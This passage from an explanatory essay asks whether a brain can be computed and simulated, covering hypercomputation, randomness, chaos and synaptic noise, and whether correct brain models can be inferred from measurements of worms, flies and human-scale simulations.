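Here the u's are inputs, and the a's, b's and c's are weights. The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and replaces lower numbers with 0 and higher numbers with 1. If all the weights are fractions, a network like this can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. If the weights can be any real number, it can compute more, because the digits of one weight can store an infinite list of answers.

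For example, to store the answers yes, no, yes, write the number q in base 4, with the digit 3 for yes and 1 for no. This gives 0.313 in base 4, or 0.859375 in decimals. One neuron reads the first answer by calculating σ(4q − 2):

- 4 × 0.859375 − 2 is 1.4375, so the neuron outputs 1, meaning yes.
- The network removes the digit it has read by calculating 4q − 3, which gives 0.4375.
- 4 × 0.4375 − 2 is −0.25, so the neuron outputs 0, meaning no.
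- The network removes this digit by calculating 4 × 0.4375 − 1, which gives 0.75, and the neuron then outputs 1 again.

If the digits of the weight q recorded whether each possible program halts, the network could solve the halting problem by reading off the answers. But all of those answers would have to be in the weight from the beginning.

The network also needs an extremely precise weight. Each time the network removes a digit, it multiplies any error by four. If the weight is wrong by one part in a thousand, the answers become unreliable after about the fifth. Reading a hundred answers would require a precision of about one part in 10⁶⁰. The strength of a real synapse depends on a limited number of molecules that move and change shape at random, so it cannot be anywhere near that precise.

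Copeland replies that Siegelmann and Sontag also analysed networks with limited precision and found that they could still outdo a Turing machine. However, their analysis limits the precision only within each computation, and longer computations need more digits, with no upper bound.

Noise that stays at a fixed level is much more damaging. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that, under broad assumptions, networks with this kind of noise can reliably do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. These networks are therefore less powerful than a Turing machine.

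Copeland's example of an analogue hypercomputer is an imaginary device that checks whether two electric charges are exactly equal. No Turing machine can always do this, for the same reason that it cannot always tell whether a voltage exactly touches a threshold. Copeland offers the device only as a logical possibility, and real charge comes in whole electrons. The relativistic computers that Pitowsky and Németi proposed are even less plausible as models of a brain, because they need something like a black hole.

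Another proposal is that the mind works by trial and error. Syropoulos describes a model by Peter Kugel in which part of the mind is a machine that can change its answer. To determine whether a program halts, the machine first outputs "no", then switches to "yes" if the program stops, as in the relativistic scheme. Its last answer is always right, but without a black hole nobody can tell whether a "no" is final. An ordinary computer can follow this procedure step by step, so a brain that worked this way would be no harder to simulate.

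### Randomness

Church showed that no program can generate an infinite random sequence. Almost every infinite sequence is beyond the reach of any program, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are far more infinite sequences than that. If someone tossed a coin forever, the probability that any program could generate the results would be zero.

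A brain has a finite number of random events, and any finite sequence can be computed, but a simulation does not need to reproduce the events one by one. Suppose a synapse releases its neurotransmitter for 30 per cent of arriving spikes. A program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each spike and release the neurotransmitter if the number is below 0.3. Over a thousand spikes, both the synapse and the program will usually release it between about 270 and 330 times. They will release it for different spikes, but the synapse's own releases would also differ if the same thousand spikes could be repeated. Whether matching the probabilities is enough depends on how accurate the simulation has to be.

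Programs usually get their random numbers from a fixed rule that produces digits with no obvious pattern. Anyone who thinks real randomness is necessary can connect the computer to a physical source. Lucas suggested counting the radium atoms that decay in half a minute, but he did not think such a device would help a machine escape his argument.

The brain also works the same whether or not its noise comes from quantum events. *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics* estimates that the complexity of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses makes behaviour far more unpredictable than quantum uncertainty does.

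Randomness does not let a machine compute anything new, either. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that if a machine that tosses a fair coin gives the right answer more than half the time, an ordinary Turing machine can find that answer too. The Turing machine works through every possible sequence of tosses and adds up the probabilities until one answer's total passes one half. This always works, but it quickly becomes slow, because even ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences.

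The proof also covers biased coins, as long as the probability of heads is a computable number. If it were uncomputable, such as the number H whose digits record which programs halt, a machine could learn its digits by tossing the coin many times and counting the heads. But each extra binary digit takes about four times as many tosses. If the brain's 86 billion neurons all fired five times a second for a century, they would produce about 10²¹ spikes. Even if every spike were a toss of the same coin, that would be enough to work out only about 35 binary digits of H, and a programmer could write those digits into the simulation.

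## Do chaos and noise rule out a correct simulation?

Chaos and noise would prevent a simulation from matching a particular brain moment by moment for long, but it could still behave in ways that brain might have. Plausible behavior is the fairer standard, because a brain restarted from the same state would also soon diverge from its first run. However, a simulation that meets this standard may disappoint someone who wants it to continue one person's life.

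### How fast differences grow

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, gives the rate. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance d₀ apart, their distance after a time t is roughly

d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt)

This holds until the copies are as different as any two random states of the system. A system with many variables has many exponents, and it is chaotic if the largest is positive. The leaky neuron has one exponent, −50 per second, because its errors shrink by a factor of e every 20 ms.

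Suppose, for illustration, that differences between two copies of a brain doubled every 10 ms, which is a Lyapunov exponent of about 69 per second. After one second they would have grown by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. To predict a voltage to within 1 mV one second ahead, a modeller would have to know the starting state to within about 10^−30 mV.

A computer can handle this by storing each variable more precisely. Each doubling of the error uses up one bit, so the program needs about 100 more bits per variable to predict one second ahead, and about 1,000 more to predict ten seconds ahead. It also has to keep ordinary numerical error equally small, which takes more computation but no new kind of method.

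No measurement could supply those digits. In a cell of typical size, a single sodium ion crossing the membrane changes the voltage by about two millionths of a millivolt. The required precision is about 10^24 times finer than that, so the last digits would not describe anything in the cell. In this example, a difference of one ion would grow to 1 mV in about 200 ms, and measuring ten times more accurately would extend the prediction by only 33 ms.

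The Lorenz equations are a three-variable model of convection and the standard example of chaos. With ordinary 16-digit numbers, different numerical methods give different solutions after roughly 35 units of model time. In *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation*, Liao and Wang (2013) calculated a reliable solution for 10,000 units by using 1,200 processors for nine days and storing every number to 4,180 digits.

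However, this path is right only for a starting state specified to about 4,000 digits. Heat makes the temperature of air fluctuate by about one part in 10^19, even in a cube ten kilometres wide. When Liao and Wang changed the starting state by 10^−20, the paths separated after about 51 units. They suggest that beyond such a point, the path of a real system may be inherently uncertain, however well anyone measures it.

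### How sensitive is the cortex?

The doubling time of 10 ms was made up, and a brain might instead damp out small disturbances, as a leaky neuron does on its own. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, tested this in the barrel cortex, the part of a rat's brain that handles touch from the whiskers. They recorded the voltage inside neurons of living rats and calculated that one extra spike in a neuron produces about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. They also recorded inside one cell and outside its neighbours at the same time, and found that a single spike detectably raised the firing rate of the local network.

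If each of those 28 spikes had the same effect, there would be nearly 800 in the next round and 22,000 in the one after. Inhibitory neurons, which lower the voltage of the cells they connect to, stop activity from growing like this. But they do not selectively cancel the extra spikes, so the total amount of firing can return to normal while the pattern of which neurons fire, and when, stays different.

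London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 mV regardless of what the animal is sensing, several times the effect of one incoming spike. They called these variations "pure noise" that carries no information. In their view, a brain can compute reliably despite this noise only by using firing rates instead of exact spike times, or by producing large, fast jumps in voltage that stand out from the noise. Such jumps were very rare in their recordings, so they concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates.

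Theorists had already predicted this kind of sensitivity. In 1996 Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky analysed large, sparsely connected networks of on-or-off neurons in which strong excitation and strong inhibition nearly cancel. In this "balanced state", a neuron's average voltage stays below the threshold, and the neuron fires only when a fluctuation pushes it over. Suppose about 100 excitatory and 100 inhibitory spikes reach a neuron within a short window, each shifting its voltage by 1 mV. They cancel on average, but each count varies by about 10, so the voltage typically ends up about 14 mV above or below its average. Occasionally it rises by 20 mV and the neuron fires. The network is chaotic, and its firing looks random even though it follows fixed rules.

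Irregular firing does not prove that a network is chaotic. *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?* (2013) shows that stable networks can produce equally irregular spikes. Whether a network is chaotic also depends on the type of neuron. *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (2010) reports chaos in networks of "theta" neurons, whose spikes build up gradually, while other researchers had found that very small differences die out in some networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

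Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, help to explain this with a model neuron whose spikes can start more or less sharply. Sharper spikes first make the network more chaotic, but past a certain point they make it less chaotic, because each neuron spends so little time on the verge of firing that few incoming spikes arrive at that moment. The network then has long, nearly stable periods with short bursts of intense chaos that involve only a few neurons. Sharp enough spikes eliminate the chaos, unless excitation is strong. Engelken and colleagues found the same reduction in chaos in a model of a cortical column with 77,169 neurons, and they think real cortical neurons operate in this regime of sparse chaos. If so, there may be no single doubling time for a brain, and a simulation could stay accurate for a while and then suddenly go wrong.

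Recent experiments also suggest that the effect of an extra spike may not be pure noise. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, used light to trigger spikes in single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice, usually a handful of spikes rather than one. They recorded the activity of 100 to 300 neighbouring neurons. Within 132 ms, about 15 per cent of the neighbours fired more and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. From the neighbours' activity, a machine-learning program could identify with about 60 per cent accuracy which of up to ten neurons the light had stimulated. The disturbance therefore carried information, although the accuracy dropped quickly once the stimulation ended.

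A few spikes can even affect what an animal does. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites research showing that stimulating a single neuron in the motor cortex can move a whisker. A simulation that got one neuron wrong might therefore get a movement wrong.

### Where the noise comes from

Noise keeps adding new differences, which chaos can then amplify. Ion channels are proteins that open and close partly at random because molecules constantly jostle them. Synapses are noisier. They store neurotransmitter in small packets called vesicles. An arriving spike often fails to release any, and sometimes a synapse releases one without a spike.

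Noise averages out only in large numbers. If each of 10,000 channels is open half of the time, the number open at any moment typically varies by about 1 per cent. With ten channels, it varies by about 32 per cent. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, explain that synapses rely on too few molecules for this noise to average out. They report that a spike at one type of connection between large cortical neurons releases a vesicle about half the time in slices of brain tissue, and perhaps only a tenth of the time in a living brain.

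Nolte and colleagues also separated the effects of noise and chaos in a detailed model of a piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the complete state of the simulation and restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers that produce the noise. After 20 ms, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as those in unrelated runs. After about 400 ms, the two runs were not detectably more alike than unrelated runs.

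They then fixed the random numbers, so that the noise did not vary between runs, and added one spike to one neuron. The runs with and without the extra spike still separated, though more slowly. A tiny pulse of current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 ms eventually had the same effect. Synaptic noise alone made the runs separate about as fast as all the noise sources together, while ion-channel noise alone took much longer.

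### A standard the brain would not meet

Trajectory match means that a model agrees with a system moment by moment. Nobody can save the state of a living brain and restart it, but if Nolte's model is roughly right, a restarted brain would behave like the restarted simulation. Different synapses would fail to transmit, and within half a second the brain's spontaneous activity would be no closer to the first run than to any other stretch of similar activity. It would be strange to call a simulation incorrect for failing a test that the brain would also fail.

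The modeller can instead compare the simulation's errors with the brain's own variation. In *What is non-hyperbolicity, that we should be mindful of it?*, Khovanov (2026) argues that every real chaotic system is noisy, so researchers should treat a measured path as one outcome of a random process. He simulates many noisy runs from exactly the same starting state and records when they spread apart. That time is the prediction horizon, and measuring the starting state more precisely cannot extend it.

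The choice of test can make a model look better than it is. Khovanov compared a machine-learning model of a chaotic system with 1,000 noisy runs and found that its prediction horizon varied widely from run to run. Comparing the model with a single noise-free run, as researchers normally do, overstated its average skill.

Sensory input makes trajectory match easier because it keeps pulling the brain's activity back towards the same pattern. When Nolte and colleagues sent identical whisker signals into their model on every run, a small group of neurons fired at the same times to within milliseconds. Noise and chaos were still present, but the input temporarily overcame them.

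Experiments on living animals support this. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice as they felt objects with their whiskers. The number of spikes per touch varied less than if the spikes came at random, and often as little as is theoretically possible. A simulation that receives the same sights, sounds and touches as a brain could therefore match some of its activity for much longer than a simulation without that input. Activity that depends less on the senses, such as daydreaming, would be much harder to match.

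### Weather and climate

A model matches a system statistically when it reproduces the range and frequency of the system's behaviours without matching it moment by moment. Weather forecasters want a trajectory match, because they need to predict whether it will rain in Leeds on Thursday. A climate model that puts a storm on 3 March 2090 does not fail if that day is sunny, as long as it produces about the right number of storms per decade. Similarly, a brain model might get right how often seizures occur, how reaction times vary, or how likely a person is to accept a bet, without predicting any single seizure, reaction or bet.

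Whether a model can make useful predictions also depends on how much detail it tries to predict. Small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in measurement adds less time to the forecast than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the second two days, and each later one half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed eight days. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call a limit of this kind the "real" butterfly effect, and they found that AI weather models lack it. One model that forecasts in 24-hour steps remains skilful for 9.3 days, but a version with one-hour steps remains skilful for only 2.0 days. They think this is because the training data leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn how these processes affect large weather patterns on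 average but don't pick up their fast-growing errors.

The exact limit of weather prediction is unsettled. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes starting conditions from which an AI model reproduced past weather for at least 33 days, more than twice the conventional limit. The researchers could find these conditions only with hindsight, and they helped a different weather model less. By analogy, a brain model without individual spikes might predict a region's average activity for longer than a very detailed one.

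A modeller who aims for a statistical match still has to choose the right statistics. When Engelken and colleagues made their networks much less chaotic, the distribution of firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes hardly changed. Two models could match a brain equally well on these measures yet respond very differently to a disturbance, such as an electrical pulse or a drug. So the comparison has to include responses to disturbances, and it should also include rare events. Khovanov points out that even when noise hides differences in typical behaviour, they can still show up in rare, large departures from it. A seizure may be one such departure.

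### Can a wrong path still be a true one?

Khovanov also solved the Lorenz equations with 1,000 equally valid versions of a standard numerical method, all starting from the same state. The solutions agreed until about 12.7 units of time, then scattered over the whole range of possible states. At most one could have been close to the correct path after that. Researchers often defend such simulations with a result called shadowing. Under certain conditions, a computed path stays close to some true path from a slightly different starting state.

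A simple rule shows how this works. It takes a number x between 0 and 2, doubles it if it is below 1, and otherwise replaces it with 4 − 2x. Starting from 0.3, the correct sequence is 0.6, 1.2, 1.6, 0.8, 1.6, 0.8, 1.6. If a computer makes an error of 0.01 on the first step only, it gets 0.61, 1.22, 1.56, 0.88, 1.76, 0.48, 0.96, and the seventh number is far from the correct 1.6. But the computer's sequence is exactly correct for a starting point of 0.305. Even if the computer makes an error of up to 0.01 on every step, some true path stays within 0.01 of the computed one forever, as long as the computed numbers stay between 0 and 2. This is because each later error of the same size requires only half as large a change to the starting point as the one before.

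The theorem that guarantees this applies to "uniformly hyperbolic" systems, in which the directions where differences grow are clearly separate everywhere from those where they shrink. Few real systems qualify. According to *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025), accurate numerical solutions generally have true paths near them for long times. But *Spatial symmetry invariance of three-dimensional Navier-Stokes turbulence* (2026) notes that shadowing can fail in systems whose growth rates fluctuate around zero over short periods. A cortex that alternates between near stability and bursts of chaos might be such a system, so relying on shadowing for brains would be unwise.

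Even where a true path exists, it may be a very unusual one. Under the rule above, nearly every starting number gives a sequence that spreads evenly between 0 and 2, with an average of 1, but 4/3 stays at 4/3 forever. An ordinary computer stores 0.3 as a binary number with 54 digits after the point. Each step removes one digit, so after 56 steps the sequence reaches 0 and stays there. The computer makes no rounding errors after storing the first number, so its path is a true one, but its long-run average is 0 instead of 1.

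Chandramoorthy and Wang (2020), in *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing*, proved that this problem can be the normal case. For some slightly altered versions of this rule, the shadowing path almost always has different long-run statistics from a typical path. They conclude that two models with nearly identical equations can have very different statistics, so a simulation might get the long-run statistics wrong as well as the exact path.

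Noise makes this less worrying for brains. According to Khovanov, statistics that jump when a noise-free model changes slightly will change smoothly if the model has a fixed amount of noise. The statistics can still depend on the amount of noise, so a modeller has to give the simulated synapses about as much randomness as real ones.

### Continuing one particular person

Suppose someone has their brain scanned and simulated so that their life can continue in a computer. The simulation would have to match this person's own range of behaviour, because matching only the statistics of people in general could produce a convincing human with someone else's memories. It should recognise their sister, tell their stories and hesitate over the choices they would find hard. Chaos does not make this impossible. Long-term memories survive deep anaesthesia, which severely disrupts the brain's moment-to-moment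 activity, so they cannot depend on the exact voltage of every neuron at the time of the scan.

A simulation that matches only the statistics of a person's behaviour would not reproduce the particular course their life would have taken. If they had a 60 per cent chance of accepting a job, a perfect statistical match would accept it in 60 per cent of runs, but no single run would show what they would actually have done. This matters more for a person than for the weather. Rain on one Tuesday makes almost no difference to the climate a century later, but someone who takes the job will have different friends, skills and memories, and may never become the person they would have been without it. Because such choices change the person, it is also hard to estimate their odds from the one life they have lived.

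If the original person is still alive, they and the simulation will soon make different choices, and neither will be making a mistake. If the person has died, the simulation no longer has an actual life to match.

Noise often leaves no definite answer to what a person would have done, so a simulation's divergence from the original is a weak reason to deny that it continues the same person. If a few synapses had happened to fail last night, you would have woken up with slightly different thoughts, and hardly anyone would say that a different person had woken up. There may be stronger reasons to deny this, for instance if being the same person requires having the same body or an unbroken physical history, which no statistical match could provide.

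## Can the right model of a brain be found from measurements?

A simulation that only has to match a brain's range of behaviour still needs the right equations, with the right numbers in them, such as the strength of every synapse. Nobody has found these for any animal, not even for a worm with 300 neurons whose wiring biologists published in 1986. Biologists can measure only some of the numbers, and many different models fit the measurements they have. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of a human brain, but they don't show this. Still, nobody can record what every neuron in a human brain does, so modellers will probably have to infer how the neurons behave from their structure.

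### The worm

OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm *C. elegans*, from its ion channels to its crawling. Its simulated worm can crawl, but signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the worm cannot react to what it touches or smells. Biologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the modellers borrowed values from similar channels in other species.

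BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, includes the return path. It simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each with many compartments, and uses 14 types of ion channel and a body with 96 muscles. The modellers compared five simulated neurons with electrical recordings from real ones and gave the others values based on their group. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched those in living worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do.

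According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the mean squared error of the correlations was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the modellers tuned the synapses to produce it. Zigzagging is only one of the things real worms do. They also learn which smells go with food, search systematically when food runs out, and sleep.

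### The fly

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain and the roughly 50 million synapses between them. Every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The strength of a connection depends only on how many synapses it has, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on which neurotransmitter the sending cell probably uses. The modellers took nearly all the other numbers from earlier work and adjusted only the effect of a single synapse, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

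The wiring matters in this model. The taste of sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the correct connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when the researchers shuffled the strengths at random. The model also led to a discovery about a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which biologists had thought attract flies to food. In the model these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar was strong, and experiments on real flies then showed the same thing.

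The largest test was a screen of 106 types of neuron. The researchers bred flies in which light would switch on one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved:

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Only 14 types moved the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right about 92 types, or 87 per cent. The model's positive predictions are more informative, because 10 of the 11 were correct, while only 13 per cent of all the types moved the proboscis. The model missed 4 of the 14 types that did.

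Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions in all, including the screen, and 91 per cent agreed with their experiments. Without the screen, the figure was 84 per cent. These are good results for such a simple model, but they are about whether particular neurons respond or matter in feeding and grooming. They don't show that the model reproduces 91 per cent of what a fly does, although people often cite the figure to describe simulated flies as 91 per cent accurate. Shiu and colleagues think the model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right.

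Most of the simulated brain is also silent during these tests, because every neuron in the model is quiet until something excites it. When the sugar neurons fire 200 times a second, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons fire. This caused some of the errors. For example, a neuron named Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect.

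### A fly with a body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. Its chief executive wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly" (Preserving Hope, *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*). The company's technical description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes how the team joined existing models of the fly's brain, visual system and body. Shiu, who is on the Eon team, had already published the brain model. The body has 87 joints and obeys simulated physics.

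The brain model responds to what the fly senses, the body moves for 15 ms, and the new sensations go back to the brain model. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from its brain to its body, but the simulation uses only a handful of them, such as two that control steering and one that controls forward speed. The team chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. A separate program, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The brain model therefore influences when the fly turns, stops or eats, but does not work out how to take a step.

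Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. It calls the signals from the fly's eyes somewhat "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does. It also warns that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reports that the brain model predicts motor behaviour at "95% accuracy". That figure is for the earlier model, which had no body, and it probably comes from the screen of 106 cell types. Eon Systems gives no accuracy figure for the fly in the video.

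Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is right. *The digital sphinx* asks whether a worm's brain could control a fly's body, a deliberately absurd combination. After reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, the model imitated real behaviour well. The training can make up for the wrong brain. Carboncopies argues that testing a fly emulation therefore requires checking both what the body does and whether the activity inside the emulation follows known biological patterns.

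### The male fly connectome

The connectome behind these models covers the fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, which is similar to our spinal cord. Newer maps cover both. *Nature* published one in June 2026 that traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*). Another, from the Janelia research campus, maps a male fly's whole central nervous system, about 166,000 neurons, including about 33,000 in the nerve cord. With the cord included, a modeller can in principle follow a signal from the brain to the neurons that move the legs.

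After the male connectome was released, many people posted videos on social media of virtual flies playing the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*, and even trading cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the projects whose code he could find. Most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained heavily on one song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or changed the connectome itself through training, so the real wiring hardly mattered. Mineault is glad that the public is playing with the data, but thinks getting an intact connectome to control a body is still a research problem.

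### Human-scale simulations

The largest simulations are mainly tests of supercomputers. In 2021 a Japanese group simulated a human-sized cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. The simulation ran on 82,944 processing nodes, 578 times slower than real time. The group checked that the cells fired at realistic rates at rest and during a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. This check is reasonable but loose, because one important cell type fired at 50 to 80 spikes a second in the simulation and the range in animal studies is 20 to 100.

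The Fudan model has 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the 164 trillion that anatomists estimate for the neocortex alone. Its wiring is based on scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 mm wide, each holding about two million neurons on average. The group tuned the synapses on a smaller network, then adjusted the full model until its simulated brain scans resembled a real person's, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But a scan tracks slow changes in blood flow, averaged over a huge number of cells, so many different networks could produce the same scan.

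None of these models meets all of the criteria for a minimal brain emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues propose. The worm model leaves out more than half of the neurons, and the human models have no connectome. The fly model comes closest. It includes the actual wiring of 91 to 98 per cent of the brain's neurons, depending on whose count is right, but it treats them all as one type of cell, except that some excite and others inhibit. Meeting the criteria would only make a model a candidate, because they don't measure how closely its predictions match the animal.

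### What scientists can measure

Modellers need recordings of what neurons do and maps of how they connect. Recording is harder because the animal has to be alive. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers have come closest with young zebrafish, which are transparent, recording about 80 per cent of the brain. In the worm they have recorded about half of the neurons.

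Even these recordings miss a lot. Most use calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein makes active neurons glow. They take between 1 and 30 pictures a second, and a neuron can spike several times between pictures. The animal usually has to keep its head still, and sessions last minutes or hours. In mice, researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once, roughly 1 per cent of the brain, at two pictures a second.

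Human recordings are far sparser. Calcium imaging requires genetic modification, so doctors have to record single neurons with electrodes, usually during brain surgery. One study recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, fewer than one in every 800 million, for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues believe it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain, because a method that resolves single cells can cover only a tiny part of such a large organ.

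Mapping has no such limit, because the tissue is dead. Researchers can preserve a brain, slice it thinly and take as long as they need to photograph it. The problem is the amount of work. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and was removed during a patient's epilepsy surgery. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but people had checked only 104 of the cells when the map came out, and each took more than three and a half hours. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take about 150 million person-years.

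Photographing a whole human brain in ten years would require about 30,000 of today's electron microscopes. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images would fill 2 to 2.8 trillion gigabytes. Compression could shrink this by a factor of up to 128, to around 20 billion gigabytes.

These costs are falling, though. Tracing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome and costs roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The latest software makes at most a tenth as many of the most important errors as earlier versions, so people have much less to correct. A human connectome looks extremely expensive, but there is no known physical reason it would be impossible.

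Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. A recent estimate for a human-scale simulation is 10¹⁹ operations a second, and xAI's existing Colossus cluster could in theory perform about ten times that. Memory and the links between chips are tighter limits, since they have improved much more slowly than processors. These estimates depend heavily on the level of detail simulated, and Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figures ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. The recent estimates also leave out the long-term changes in synapses that underlie learning, so a simulation with only the estimated resources could not form new memories.

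### Many models fit the same data

More data does not always identify the right model. Suppose that neurons A and B always fire together, and that each time they do, the voltage of neuron C rises by 3 mV. A might contribute 1 mV and B 2 mV, A might contribute all 3 mV, or A might raise the voltage by 5 mV while B, which is inhibitory, lowers it by 2 mV. Even years of recordings from these neurons would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same recordings. Making A fire on its own and measuring C would.

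The three versions behave differently in a new situation. If an injury silences B, C's voltage will rise by 1 mV, 3 mV or 5 mV when A fires, depending on the version.

Real circuits have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder studied a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They simulated more than 20 million versions of it, each with three model cells but different synapse strengths and cell properties. About 450,000 versions, or roughly 2 per cent, produced a rhythm like the one in real animals. Some of these had very different settings, so that a synapse could be strong in one and weak in another. Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when different mechanisms produce the same result.

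Degeneracy makes it harder to know that a model is right, but it can also make a useful model easier to find. If 450,000 versions produce a normal stomach rhythm, the modeller does not need the exact one that a particular lobster uses. But 98 per cent of the versions failed, so the numbers cannot be chosen arbitrarily. Versions that agree under normal conditions may behave differently when the animal gets warmer or receives a drug. The exact numbers matter more in a simulation of one particular person, since that person's memories probably depend on the strengths of their own synapses.

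Switching neurons on and off while recording the others is the best way to narrow down the possible models. A fly's 140,000 neurons make about 20 billion pairs, far too many to test one by one. But synapses connect only about 0.01 per cent of those pairs, so Pospisil and colleagues have proposed using the connectome to decide which pairs to test, which would leave about two million. That would be an enormous experiment, conceivable in a fly but not in a human, because nobody can switch single chosen neurons on and off throughout a living person's brain.

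### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome alone is often not enough to predict how a circuit in the worm behaves. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what would be expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with.

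Many of these chemicals are neuromodulators, which change how neurons respond instead of simply exciting or inhibiting them. Hunger, fear and sleepiness all depend on them. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that often act this way, and in 2025 none of the worm simulations included them. The fly model leaves them out too, and Shiu and colleagues found a case where this probably mattered. Flies need a neuron named Usnea to start feeding, but it was unimportant in the model. In Usnea alone, the researchers blocked a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides, and the flies had the same trouble feeding as when the neuron was silenced.

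Electron microscope images reveal little about a synapse's strength or a cell's ion channels, and they often miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neurons. Wiring also varies between individuals. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, although mostly the same neurons touch each other in both. Nobody knows how much of this variation affects behaviour.

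Some methods show promise for filling these gaps. Holler and colleagues measured synapses in slices of mouse cortex, photographed the same synapses with an electron microscope, and found in 2021 that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that fine detail is visible under an ordinary microscope, can also show which proteins are present. A modeller could then estimate a cell's properties from its shape and chemistry.

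Modellers may also need to find fewer numbers than it seems, because neurons come in types. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system and assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which left only 734 numbers to find. They found these by training the model, which used the real wiring, to detect motion in film clips. The model reproduced several known responses of the fly's cells, although it was not fitted to recordings of them. This is strong evidence that wiring, cell types and a known function can together determine much of how a circuit behaves. But the fly's visual system is unusually regular, with similar circuits repeated in hundreds of columns, and Carboncopies points out that the model does not describe any specific fly. The parts of a human brain that store a person's memories are probably much less regular.

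### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith think that the missing data is a symptom of a deeper problem. Their main target is artificial general intelligence, which they believe is impossible, but they also reply to the argument from physics that a computer could simulate a brain. They accept that the brain is entirely physical, and they do not claim that its behaviour is uncomputable. Their objection is that a computer can only run a model that someone has given it, and that nobody can obtain the model in this case:

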